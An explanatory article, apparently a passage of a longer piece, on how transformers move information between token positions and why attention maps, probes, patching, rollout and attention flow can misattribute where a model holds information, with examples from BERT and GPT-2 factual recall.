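# When Information Moves to Unexpected Token Positions in Transformers and Misleads Attribution

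## How information moves between token positions, and how researchers trace it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, by keeping one vector for each element and updating all the vectors at every layer. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers tend to name each vector after the word or patch at its position, and to treat that name as a description of what the vector contains. This causes trouble because the layers also copy information between positions. What one word contributes to the answer may end up in the vector of another word, or of a comma.

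Suppose a language model has to label a film review as positive or negative, and the review begins "The acting was awful, and I left before the end". When the model reaches the last word, information about the review's sentiment could be stored at "awful", which is the obvious guess, or at the comma, "left", "end", or several positions at once. Rereading the review can't show which, and neither can some of the most popular pictures of what goes on inside these models.

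### What each layer does

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A token's position is its place in the sequence. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of language models, has 12 layers in its smallest version and 48 in its largest. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

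Every layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and both add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ comes from the attention block and $m$ from the feed-forward block. The running sum at a position is the residual stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) it figures as the model's main communication channel: whatever an early block adds at a position stays available to every later block at that position, unless something removes it. Removal does happen. Gurnee and colleagues, whom the primer cites, studied a small language model in which several attention heads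 cancel what a first-layer head wrote. So a position that holds a piece of information at layer 5 need not hold it at layer 20.

An attention block contains several heads that work side by side. In each head, every position $t$ turns its hidden state into three shorter vectors by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The head compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position $i$ it may use, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and averages the values under those weights:

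$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A final matrix maps $o_t$ to the width of the residual stream, and the block sums the results from all heads. An attention map is a table or picture of the weights $\alpha$ for a head or a layer. It leaves out the values $v$, so it shows how much position $t$ draws from position $i$ but not what information it draws.

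The feed-forward block is a small network that runs on each position separately. It can combine information already at a position. For example, once "not" and "bad" have both reached one position, it can turn them into something like mild approval. Neither it nor the normalisation steps between blocks can bring in information from other positions, so attention is the only operation that moves information between them. *Sightline* (2026), a method for tracing data through applications built on language models, relies on this fact but makes an exception for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also carry information along the sequence.

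The sums in the formula stop at position $t$ because language models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In the review, the hidden states at "The", "acting" and "was" are therefore the same at every layer whether the next word is "awful" or "superb", and the verdict can be represented at "awful" or any later position, but not before. An explanation of a causal model that places information before the word that supplied it can be rejected without an experiment. Bidirectional models, such as Google's BERT from 2018 and most vision transformers, have no causal mask, so "awful" can change the vector at "The" and this check doesn't apply.

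### Which words matter, and which position holds the information

Explaining why a model outputs the label "negative" can mean identifying the source tokens, which are the input tokens whose wording supplies the information the output depends on. It can also mean identifying the carrier positions, which are the positions whose hidden states hold that information at a given layer in the form that later computation uses. The two may coincide, but the architecture doesn't require it.

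Deletion deals with the words. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, write the importance of word $i$ for an output class $c$ as

$$f_c(x_{1:n}) - f_c(x_{1:n}\,|\,x_i=0)$$

which is the model's score for the class on the full text, minus its score after the word's input vector becomes zero. Scores of this kind, one per input token, are token attributions. Delete "awful", watch the score for "negative" collapse, and the dependence is plain. It makes no difference whether the information stayed at "awful" all the way up or passed through three other positions, since the method ignores the route.

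Deletion can also produce misleading attributions. Text with tokens removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score can drop for that reason alone. Deletion can also concentrate credit on too few tokens. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) gives an artificial example in which a model must decide whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. Erasing as much as possible without changing the answer leaves a single 8 with all the credit. Both errors concern which input tokens the output depends on, since deletion doesn't measure where the model holds information about them.

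An attention map can mislead readers about where a model gets its information. Suppose a model is classifying a film review. In layer 3, a comma's position attends mostly to the earlier word "awful" and copies its negative sentiment. In layer 10, the last position gives the comma a weight of 0.6 and "awful" a weight of 0.05. These numbers are invented, but work on sentiment has found clause meaning stored at commas and full stops. A reader who takes the layer 10 map at face value would conclude that the model judges films by their punctuation. Another reader might dismiss the weight on the comma as noise and conclude that the last position reads the sentiment directly from "awful", when it actually reads it from the comma. The map can't rule out noise either, because a weight of 0.6 moves no relevant information if the value vector at that position has no bearing on the sentiment.

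Bastings and Filippova trace the problem to mixing, meaning that the representation an attention weight applies to may already contain information from other inputs. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) pointed out in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that this mixing gets worse with every layer of a transformer. They proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much information from each input token reaches a later position.

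A heat map of hidden states has the same weakness. A researcher scores the vector at each position for negativity and colours the words by score. If the comma is dark red, the colour describes the vector at that position after ten layers of copying, while the label shows the original input token. A red "awful" can also mislead, because the vector there may still encode negativity long after attention has stopped moving information from it to later positions.

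Deleting the comma from the text wouldn't help either, because the model would then be processing a different sentence and might gather the verdict at "and" instead. To learn what the comma's position does in the original sentence, researchers have to keep the text the same and change the hidden state there.

### The 2019 argument over attention

Much of the suspicion of attention maps comes from a dispute about recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient and deletion measures of word importance, and that very different weights often gave the same prediction. In one film review, they could shift the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and the model's output stayed at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted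 the weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and altered them one example at a time, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend that way. Even if a rival explanation exists, attention can still be one of several explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave trained weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On a task of spotting diabetes in hospital records, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.753 with those weights, 0.404 with uniform ones and 0.503 with weights trained to mislead. Bastings and Filippova (2020) thought that most people in the argument wanted to know which input words mattered, and should use methods designed for that. According to Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, attention maps are still widely used for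 debugging.

One of Jain and Wallace's comparisons is more relevant to transformers than the dispute itself. They also tested models whose encoder processes each word separately, with no mixing between words before the attention layer. In these models, the rank correlation between attention and gradient importance, where 1 is perfect agreement, was higher on every dataset. It rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews, and from 0.17 to 0.84 on a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts. When a vector contains information about only its own word, a weight on the vector is close to a weight on the word. The two encoders also differ in other ways, so mixing may not explain the whole gap.

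### What a probe can and cannot establish

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property, here "positive" or "negative", from the hidden state at one position and layer. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information and that a simple classifier can recover it. But a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers need a control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard control, in which researchers assign random labels to word types, retrain the probe and compare the results.

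A probe's accuracy alone cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, the probe is trained after the model's training has finished and plays no part in the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the possibility that the information is left over from earlier processing and not used by any later computation.

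Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested whether the information that can be decoded at each position is also used by the model. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. The model has one position for each image patch and an extra one, the CLS token, from which it takes its answer. In the middle layers, a probe on the CLS position gave the count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping in the CLS state from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. That swap changed the answer only in the final layers. For patches that contained shapes, swaps changed the answer in the middle layers, where probes did poorly, but not in the final layers, where probes did well.

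In one of those middle-layer swaps, the researchers took the state at shape A from an image that contained shapes A and B, and put it at shape A in an image that contained only A. The image patch at A looked the same in both. The model's answer went from 1 to 2, so the position of A had picked up some information about B. How much it had picked up is less clear, because the same kind of swap from an image with three shapes into an image with only one of them raised the count from 1 to 2 and never to 3. These results come from one small model and 20 pairs of synthetic images.

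The gap also appears in a language model of ordinary size. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models, into features. It then compares the features the probe weights most with those to which the model's output is most sensitive. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of probe-only features and 1% for random ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirming those hypotheses by other means.

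### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, a researcher replaces an attention head's output, or the hidden state at a position, with zero or with its average over many texts, then observes the model's output. If the answer gets worse, it depended on what was removed, but ablation does not show what the removed part contributed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. An ablation that destroys any one of these facts can break the answer.

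Activation patching narrows things down by replacing an activation with its value from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out three runs. Applied to the review, the first run uses the clean prompt, with "awful", and saves the hidden states. The second uses a corrupted prompt, with "superb" in its place. The third repeats the corrupted prompt with a single saved state put back. The usual measure is the logit difference $LD$, the gap between the model's scores for the two candidate answers, on a scale fixed by the first two runs:

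$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means full restoration. If putting back only the comma's state at layer 10 gives 0.8, that state is enough to restore most of the difference between the two reviews, even though the token itself is only a comma.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction denoising, and it tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the clean state was necessary. The two tests can give opposite results. If the answer requires information at both of two positions, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting only one breaks it. If either position is enough on its own, restoring one recovers the answer and corrupting one does no harm, so a researcher who ran only the noising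 test would conclude that neither position mattered.

In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron at that position responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompt is made of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though neither word is in the input. Restoring the head's output alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies everything involved: the head, the neuron and both words.

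Patching cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that deal with the person but misses the ones that make the answer a country.

### Tracing the route

A patch at one position changes everything the model later computes from it. Path patching restricts the change to one chosen route, say from a head in layer 5 to a head in layer 9. In the procedure of *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the experimenter patches the sending head, freezes the other attention heads at their normal values, records what the receiving component now computes, and reruns the model with only that value changed. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalizes the idea into a formalism for claims about where a behaviour happens. Path patching can distinguish a component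 that acts on another directly from one that acts through a third, but it does not by itself identify the information that travels along the route. To identify it, Heimersheim and Nanda would then patch the same route with prompts that differ in only one word.

Attention knockout stops one position from reading another directly. To block position $r$ from reading position $c$, Geva and colleagues set the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of a layer and for several neighbouring layers at once. If the answer suffers, information that mattered was passing directly from $c$ to $r$ at those layers. Geva and colleagues distinguish knockout, which tests where information travels, from restoring hidden states, which tests where it resides. A knockout that does no damage is hard to interpret, since the information may have reached $r$ through a third position. Blocking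 $c$ also increases $r$'s attention to other positions, because the remaining weights must still sum to one.

### Unnatural states and back-up components

Interventions put the model into a state that no text produced, so its response may reflect the disturbance more than how the model normally works. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small. They used prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain heads at the last position attend to the right name and copy it, and on clean prompts they gave that name an average attention of 0.58. Swapping one name for the other preserved this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged. Adding random noise to the vector of the repeated name left the heads' attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads then recovered the answer fully after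 the swap (1.04 on the scale above) but only about halfway after the noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable word exists.

Combining values from real runs can still produce a state that does not occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a two-dimensional proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of one state at the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. This is harmless if later layers ignore the direction of the departure, but not if the new state activates a pathway that normal text never uses and that happens to produce the expected answer.

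In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which successful interventions were spurious. On a pronoun task, two common measures of a patched state's distance from natural states were worse than chance at identifying the spurious successes. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task. Those successes came from a search that optimised the patch after the researchers had barred it from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. These results are fairly reassuring about plain patching between matched prompts, but the check on neuron ranges misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

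An intervention can also understate a component's effect. When researchers ablate one component, others often compensate for part of its effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents this for factual recall. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that setting at about 70%, so a component that added $X$ to the right answer's score appears to have added only $0.3X$. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to many models and to ordinary text, and describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

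*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no unit becomes active in response to an ablation. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal inside four language models, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much each of 81 downstream units contributed to a true-or-false verdict. For 68 units, the contribution was linear in $\lambda$ with a nonzero slope, $E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$. In 52 of those, $\gamma$ was negative, so the unit counteracts the signal even in the undisturbed model. Removing the signal also removes this counteracting effect, which looks like repair. The researchers had selected units that write words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ for other units. Whether units respond to the ablation or were already counteracting the signal, a small drop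 after ablating the comma's hidden state is weak evidence that the verdict was not there.

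## BERT: how much of a word remains at its own position

Naming a hidden state after the word at its position makes sense only if most of its content still comes from that word. Many early studies of BERT assumed that it does. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) made the first careful measurement, using BERT-base (12 layers of 12 heads, with 768-component hidden states) on 408 inputs of 26 to 92 tokens. By one measure, only about a tenth of a typical hidden state in the last layer comes from its own word, yet a linear map can still identify that word 93% of the time.

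### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues first examined attention maps and argued that a head can produce the same output with different weights. Suppose the value vectors have one component each, and three positions have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The second token looks most important in the first map and least important in the second, but later layers receive the same number.

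In BERT, the value vectors have 64 components. For an input of $n$ tokens, let $A$ be a head's attention matrix, and let row $i$ of a second matrix $T$ be the vector that position $i$ would contribute at a weight of 1. The head's output is $AT$. Since every row of $T$ comes from a 64-component value vector, the rank of $T$ is at most 64. When $n$ is larger than that, there are row vectors $\tilde a$, other than zero, for which

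$$\tilde a\,T = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (a+\tilde a)\,T = a\,T$$

These vectors form the left null space of $T$, which has at least $n-64$ dimensions. Attention weights must also sum to one, which removes one more dimension. They can't be negative, but softmax weights are always positive and remain so under a small enough change. For a passage of 128 tokens, the weights could therefore change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output.

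Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found that this argument is incomplete because the head must also be able to compute the alternative weights from its queries and keys. Those vectors have 64 components too, so the matrix of scores before the softmax has a rank of at most 64. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier, took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review. All of these sets required scores of a higher rank than the head can produce. Attention weights are therefore harder to replace than Brunner and colleagues thought, although they are not guaranteed to be unique.

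The gap doesn't affect the remedy that Brunner and colleagues proposed. They split the weights into a part that lies in the null space and a part at right angles to it, and called the second part effective attention:

$$A^{\perp} = A - \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}(A)$$

The subtracted part adds nothing to the output, even if the head could not have produced other weights. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These values don't sum to one, and effective attention can also be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that such values are hard to interpret. The method also changes nothing for most texts of up to 64 tokens, because their null space normally contains only zero. The review "The acting was awful, and I left before the end" is 13 tokens long in BERT, so its raw and effective attention would be identical.

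### The peak on the separator

BERT's input marks the end of each segment of text with a special token, SEP. Clark and colleagues found that SEP attracts very large attention weights in the middle layers, and they suggested that a head attends to SEP when its usual function doesn't apply. Brunner and colleagues reused their data and found that the peak on SEP disappears in the average effective attention, as does a sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12. Most of the weight on SEP was in the null space, where it doesn't affect the output.

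*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) offers a simpler explanation: the vectors SEP contributes are small, so even a large weight on them adds little. The two accounts are closely related, because if a position's row in $T$ were exactly zero, all the weight on that position would fall in the null space. SEP was an early example of what researchers now call an attention sink.

Brunner and colleagues illustrated the effect on individual weights with a single passage, and warned against reading too much into it. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested it more widely, on five language tasks. They sorted attention maps by visual pattern. One pattern, a vertical stripe, usually marks heavy weight on SEP or CLS. On a question-answering task, its share of the maps fell from 27.9% to 5.1% when they switched to effective attention. In the final layer,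 SEP lost its dominance on every task except film-review classification. The weight on CLS hardly changed, although in Brunner and colleagues' passage it had vanished along with the weight on SEP.

Effective attention gives a better idea of which positions a head draws on, but not of how far mixing has changed the vectors there.

### The share of a word in its own hidden state

To measure that mixing, Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly the hidden state at position $j$ responds to a small change in each input vector. With $x_i^0$ for the input vector of token $i$ and $x_j^{\ell}$ for the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $\ell$, the contribution of token $i$ is

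$$c_{i,j}^{\ell} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial x_j^{\ell} / \partial x_i^{0} \right\rVert_2}{\sum_{k} \left\lVert \partial x_j^{\ell} / \partial x_k^{0} \right\rVert_2}$$

The contributions to any one hidden state sum to 1, and $c_{j,j}^{\ell}$ is the share that comes from the input token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

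Even a low percentage can reflect a strong influence here, because the inputs had 58 tokens on average and an equal share would be about 1.7%. If a word had 25 times as much influence on its own position as the average other token, its share would be only 25/(25+57), or 30.5%, because the other 57 contributions add up. A share of 10.7% still means about seven times the influence of the average other token. In the first three layers, a position's own token always contributed the most. Some other token contributed more at 18% of positions in layer 6, and at 30% in the last two layers.

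Most of the outside influence came from nearby words. The CLS position instead drew mainly on the tokens around the first SEP, which separates the two sentences, probably because BERT was trained to judge from CLS whether the second sentence followed the first. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) later applied the same method to individual attention heads, so that a head's output could be related to the input tokens as well as the hidden states it draws on.

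The mixing looks much milder by a different measure. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the output of each attention block into two vectors, one from other positions and one that the position keeps from its own vector, and compares their lengths. In BERT, the part from other positions averaged 18.8% of the total, so by this measure a typical block leaves about four fifths of a hidden state in place.

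The two results are compatible because they count contributions differently. Kobayashi and colleagues added up the vectors from all other positions before measuring the length, so vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Hidden Token Attribution adds up lengths, which can't cancel. It also accumulates contributions over all layers so far and includes the feed-forward blocks and any effect that a changed word has on the attention weights. The percentage of a word that remains at its position therefore depends on how contribution is defined.

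### Why the word is still identifiable

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether the original token can be recovered from a hidden state. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the input vector at the same position from a hidden state, then found the closest match to the prediction among the input vectors of the same text. In the last layer, this match was the right token 93% of the time.

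The test is relatively easy because the map only had to choose among a few dozen candidates and could use either the word or its position, since BERT's input vectors encode both. Brunner and colleagues doubted that position explains the result, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

In the last layer, a token other than the original contributes most at 30% of positions, but the map fails to recover the original token at only 7%. Even if all the failures were among those 30%, the original token would be outweighed but still recoverable in at least 23% of all positions.

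This is possible because a token can be recovered even if it accounts for only a small part of the vector. Suppose a tenth of the state at "awful" is specific to that word, and the rest is context that lies in other directions. A linear map can remove the context and amplify what is left. A vector with 768 dimensions has plenty of room for a small trace of this kind.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden states at the last position of a language model with a causal mask, under standard assumptions about how the model is initialized and trained. They found no matching states in about 5 billion comparisons between prompts. In principle, the last hidden state therefore identifies every word of the prompt, including words that have almost no effect on the answer.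 In the first layer of one Llama model, the closest pair of states was only 0.001 apart. A difference that small is enough to identify the prompt but may not affect what the model writes.

The trace of a word also changes form from layer to layer. When Brunner and colleagues applied a map trained on layer 1 to the last two layers, its accuracy fell below 70%. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) used no learned map. They took a BERT model trained to classify film reviews and looked up the vocabulary entry nearest to each hidden state. In one negative review, the state at "ashamed" was closest to "ashamed" up to layer 9. From layer 10 it was closest to SEP, and by the last layer the five nearest entries included "2005" and "courses". A word can thus seem lost in a direct comparison with the input vectors when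 a learned map might still find it.

The 93% figure is only partly reassuring for someone reading an attention map, because a head that attends to "awful" could be using either the trace of the word or information from the context around it.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema took up the problem from there. Attention rollout and their second method, attention flow, both work from the attention weights alone.

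Rollout starts from the way a layer updates its hidden states. If $X_\ell$ is the matrix of hidden states, $W_\ell$ is the attention matrix averaged over all heads, and one ignores the value matrices, the feed-forward blocks and normalisation, then

$$X_{\ell} = X_{\ell-1} + W_\ell X_{\ell-1} = (W_\ell + I)\,X_{\ell-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, which keeps each position's old vector. Abnar and Zuidema rescaled the sum so that each row adds up to one, and multiplied the results across layers:

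$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde A_\ell = A_\ell\,\tilde A_{\ell-1}, \qquad \tilde A_1 = A_1$$

Information can get from an input token to a later position by many paths. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the matrix product sums the weights of all the paths. If half of "awful" reaches the comma and half of the comma reaches the last position, then a quarter of "awful" reaches the last position by this path.

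Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so the path in this example would carry a half. For each input token, a maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest total flow that can pass between that token and the later position without exceeding any capacity. It runs separately for each token, so the scores need not sum to one.

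Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task where the important word is known. A model is given the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. The answer depends on "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. Their model had six layers and no causal mask, made its prediction from a CLS position and was right 96% of the time. As a reference, they used blank-out, which replaces one word at a time with an "unknown" token and records how much the probability of the right answer changes. They then computed the rank correlation between these scores and the attention from CLS, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

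| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The raw attention weights agree well with blank-out in layer 1, where each position still holds only its own word, but hardly at all in layer 3. One would expect this if mixing between positions were the problem. For rollout and flow, agreement increases with depth and stays high.

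The first column also shows a side effect of the residual term. In layer 1, rollout is raw attention with every weight halved and 0.5 added to the weight of CLS on itself. This moves CLS to the top of the ranking without reordering the other tokens, and that change alone lowers the correlation from 0.69 to 0.32.

Blank-out is a form of deletion, so high agreement with it is evidence that rollout identifies the words the answer depends on, but not that it shows where the model holds the information.

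The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly vanished on a real sentiment model. Abnar and Zuidema trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews, and this time compared the scores with input gradients on 100 examples. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The switch to gradients doesn't explain the drop, because the correlations with gradients on the verb task were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

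Part of the trouble may be the assumption that attention and the residual stream always contribute half each. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) tested this on BERT models trained for three tasks. On film reviews, standard rollout had a correlation of −0.24 with a gradient measure. The revised method still multiplied across layers, but it replaced the raw attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that positions contribute, replaced the fixed half with a measured proportion, and included both normalisation steps. This raised the figure to 0.77. With only the first normalisation step, the correlation fell to −0.21, so including more of the layer can make the estimate worse until all the parts are included. Gradients only estimate importance, and these tests didn't change any hidden states. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanations for breast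 MRI classifiers, still describes rollout as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification.

### A worked example with "awful" and a comma

This example can be calculated by hand because it uses a model with two layers and one head per layer, and only three positions from the review, which are "awful", the comma and the final position. In layer 1, the comma gives a weight of 0.9 to "awful" and 0.1 to itself, while the other two positions each attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the final position gives 0.1 to "awful", 0.8 to the comma and 0.1 to itself.

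The raw map of layer 2 favours the comma over "awful" by 8 to 1. For rollout, the first step is to mix in the residual term. In layer 1, the comma's weights become 0.45 for "awful" and 0.55 for itself. In layer 2, the final position's weights become 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. Multiplying along the paths gives

$$\text{awful: } 0.05 + 0.40\times0.45 = 0.23, \qquad \text{comma: } 0.40\times0.55 = 0.22, \qquad \text{final: } 0.55$$

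Attention flow now gives nearly equal scores to "awful" (0.45) and the comma (0.40), and a higher score to the final position's own token (0.55).

The result depends heavily on the size of the residual term. The table shows the rollout calculation repeated with three values of this term. The last value is close to the average that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT.

| Share given to the residual stream | "awful" | comma | final position |
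|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

The attention weights are the same in all three rows. With no residual term, "awful" gets ten times as much credit as the comma. With a residual term of 0.8, the comma gets more than twice as much credit as "awful".

Choosing the right value still wouldn't reveal what the head copied. Two models could share all these weights but have different value matrices. In the first, the comma's position receives the negative sentiment of "awful" in layer 1, and the final position gets it from there. In the second, the comma's position receives only the fact that an adjective came before it, and the final position gets the sentiment directly from "awful", where the signal is strong enough that a weight of 0.1 is sufficient. Raw attention, rollout and flow give identical scores for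 both models, although the comma is a carrier position for the sentiment only in the first.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, a measure that does take the values into account. It sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the queries and keys unchanged, and measures the token's contribution by how much another position's representation changes. But it would attribute some contribution to the comma in the second model too, because the fact about the adjective does reach the final position.

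Activation patching can distinguish the two models. If a researcher copies the comma's state after layer 1 from the run with "awful" into a run with "superb" instead, the prediction should move back towards negative in the first model and stay positive in the second.

### Orderly pictures of scrambled input

People still read attention maps as pictures of relations between words, partly because the maps often look sensible. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) present *LLMs Explain't* as a post-mortem of their own attempt to do this. They wanted to know how language models represent abstraction, for example whether some head links "Labradoodle" to "dog". They followed the usual procedure of extracting the maps, picking out the largest weights and comparing them with the relations they expected.

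They then shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, but the maps still looked linguistically structured. They also found that by the middle layers, hidden states had moved well away from the input vectors of their own tokens, and concluded that a map of those layers can't be read as a set of links between words.

The paper gives no figures for these results, so it's hard to judge how orderly the disturbed maps were or how much they differed from the originals. Some order should survive shuffling, because a head that always attends to the previous position, or to SEP, produces the same diagonal or stripe whatever the words are. The finding about hidden states is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on a direct comparison with the input vectors. Brunner and colleagues saw the same decline in their direct comparison, but their linear map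 still recovered 93% of the tokens.

The shuffling test casts more doubt on the usual way of reading the maps. If a scrambled sentence produces a map that looks as meaningful as the original sentence's map, then a meaningful-looking map is not evidence that a head has detected a relation between two words.

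## Factual recall: a name's facts are gathered at its last token

The measurements on BERT show that hidden states mix information from many words, but not whether a model relies on that mixture when it answers. Factual recall is a good test of this because researchers know which words supply the information. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a language model needs information from both the name and the relation ("is owned by") to reach the last position, where it predicts the next word. In GPT-style models, facts about the company usually gather first at the last token of its name, "Music".

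### Restoring one hidden state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found this pattern with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise instead of a different word. With "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the researcher adds noise to the input vectors of the name's tokens, which makes "Paris" much less likely, and then restores one hidden state from the clean run. The resulting gain in probability is the indirect effect of that state:

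$$\mathrm{IE}_i^{\ell} = P(\text{Paris}\mid \text{noise, with } x_i^{\ell} \text{ restored}) - P(\text{Paris}\mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues did this for every position and layer, using 1,000 facts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the layer-15 state at the name's last token recovered an average of 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. States at the name's earlier tokens had little effect. The prompt's last position also had large effects in the upper layers, as expected, because the prediction comes from there.

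They then restored only the outputs of feed-forward or attention blocks, ten layers at a time. At the last token of the name, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Next, they restored a hidden state but kept the feed-forward outputs at that position at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that an early state at "Tower" can identify the landmark, but feed-forward blocks still have to add the model's stored facts about it.

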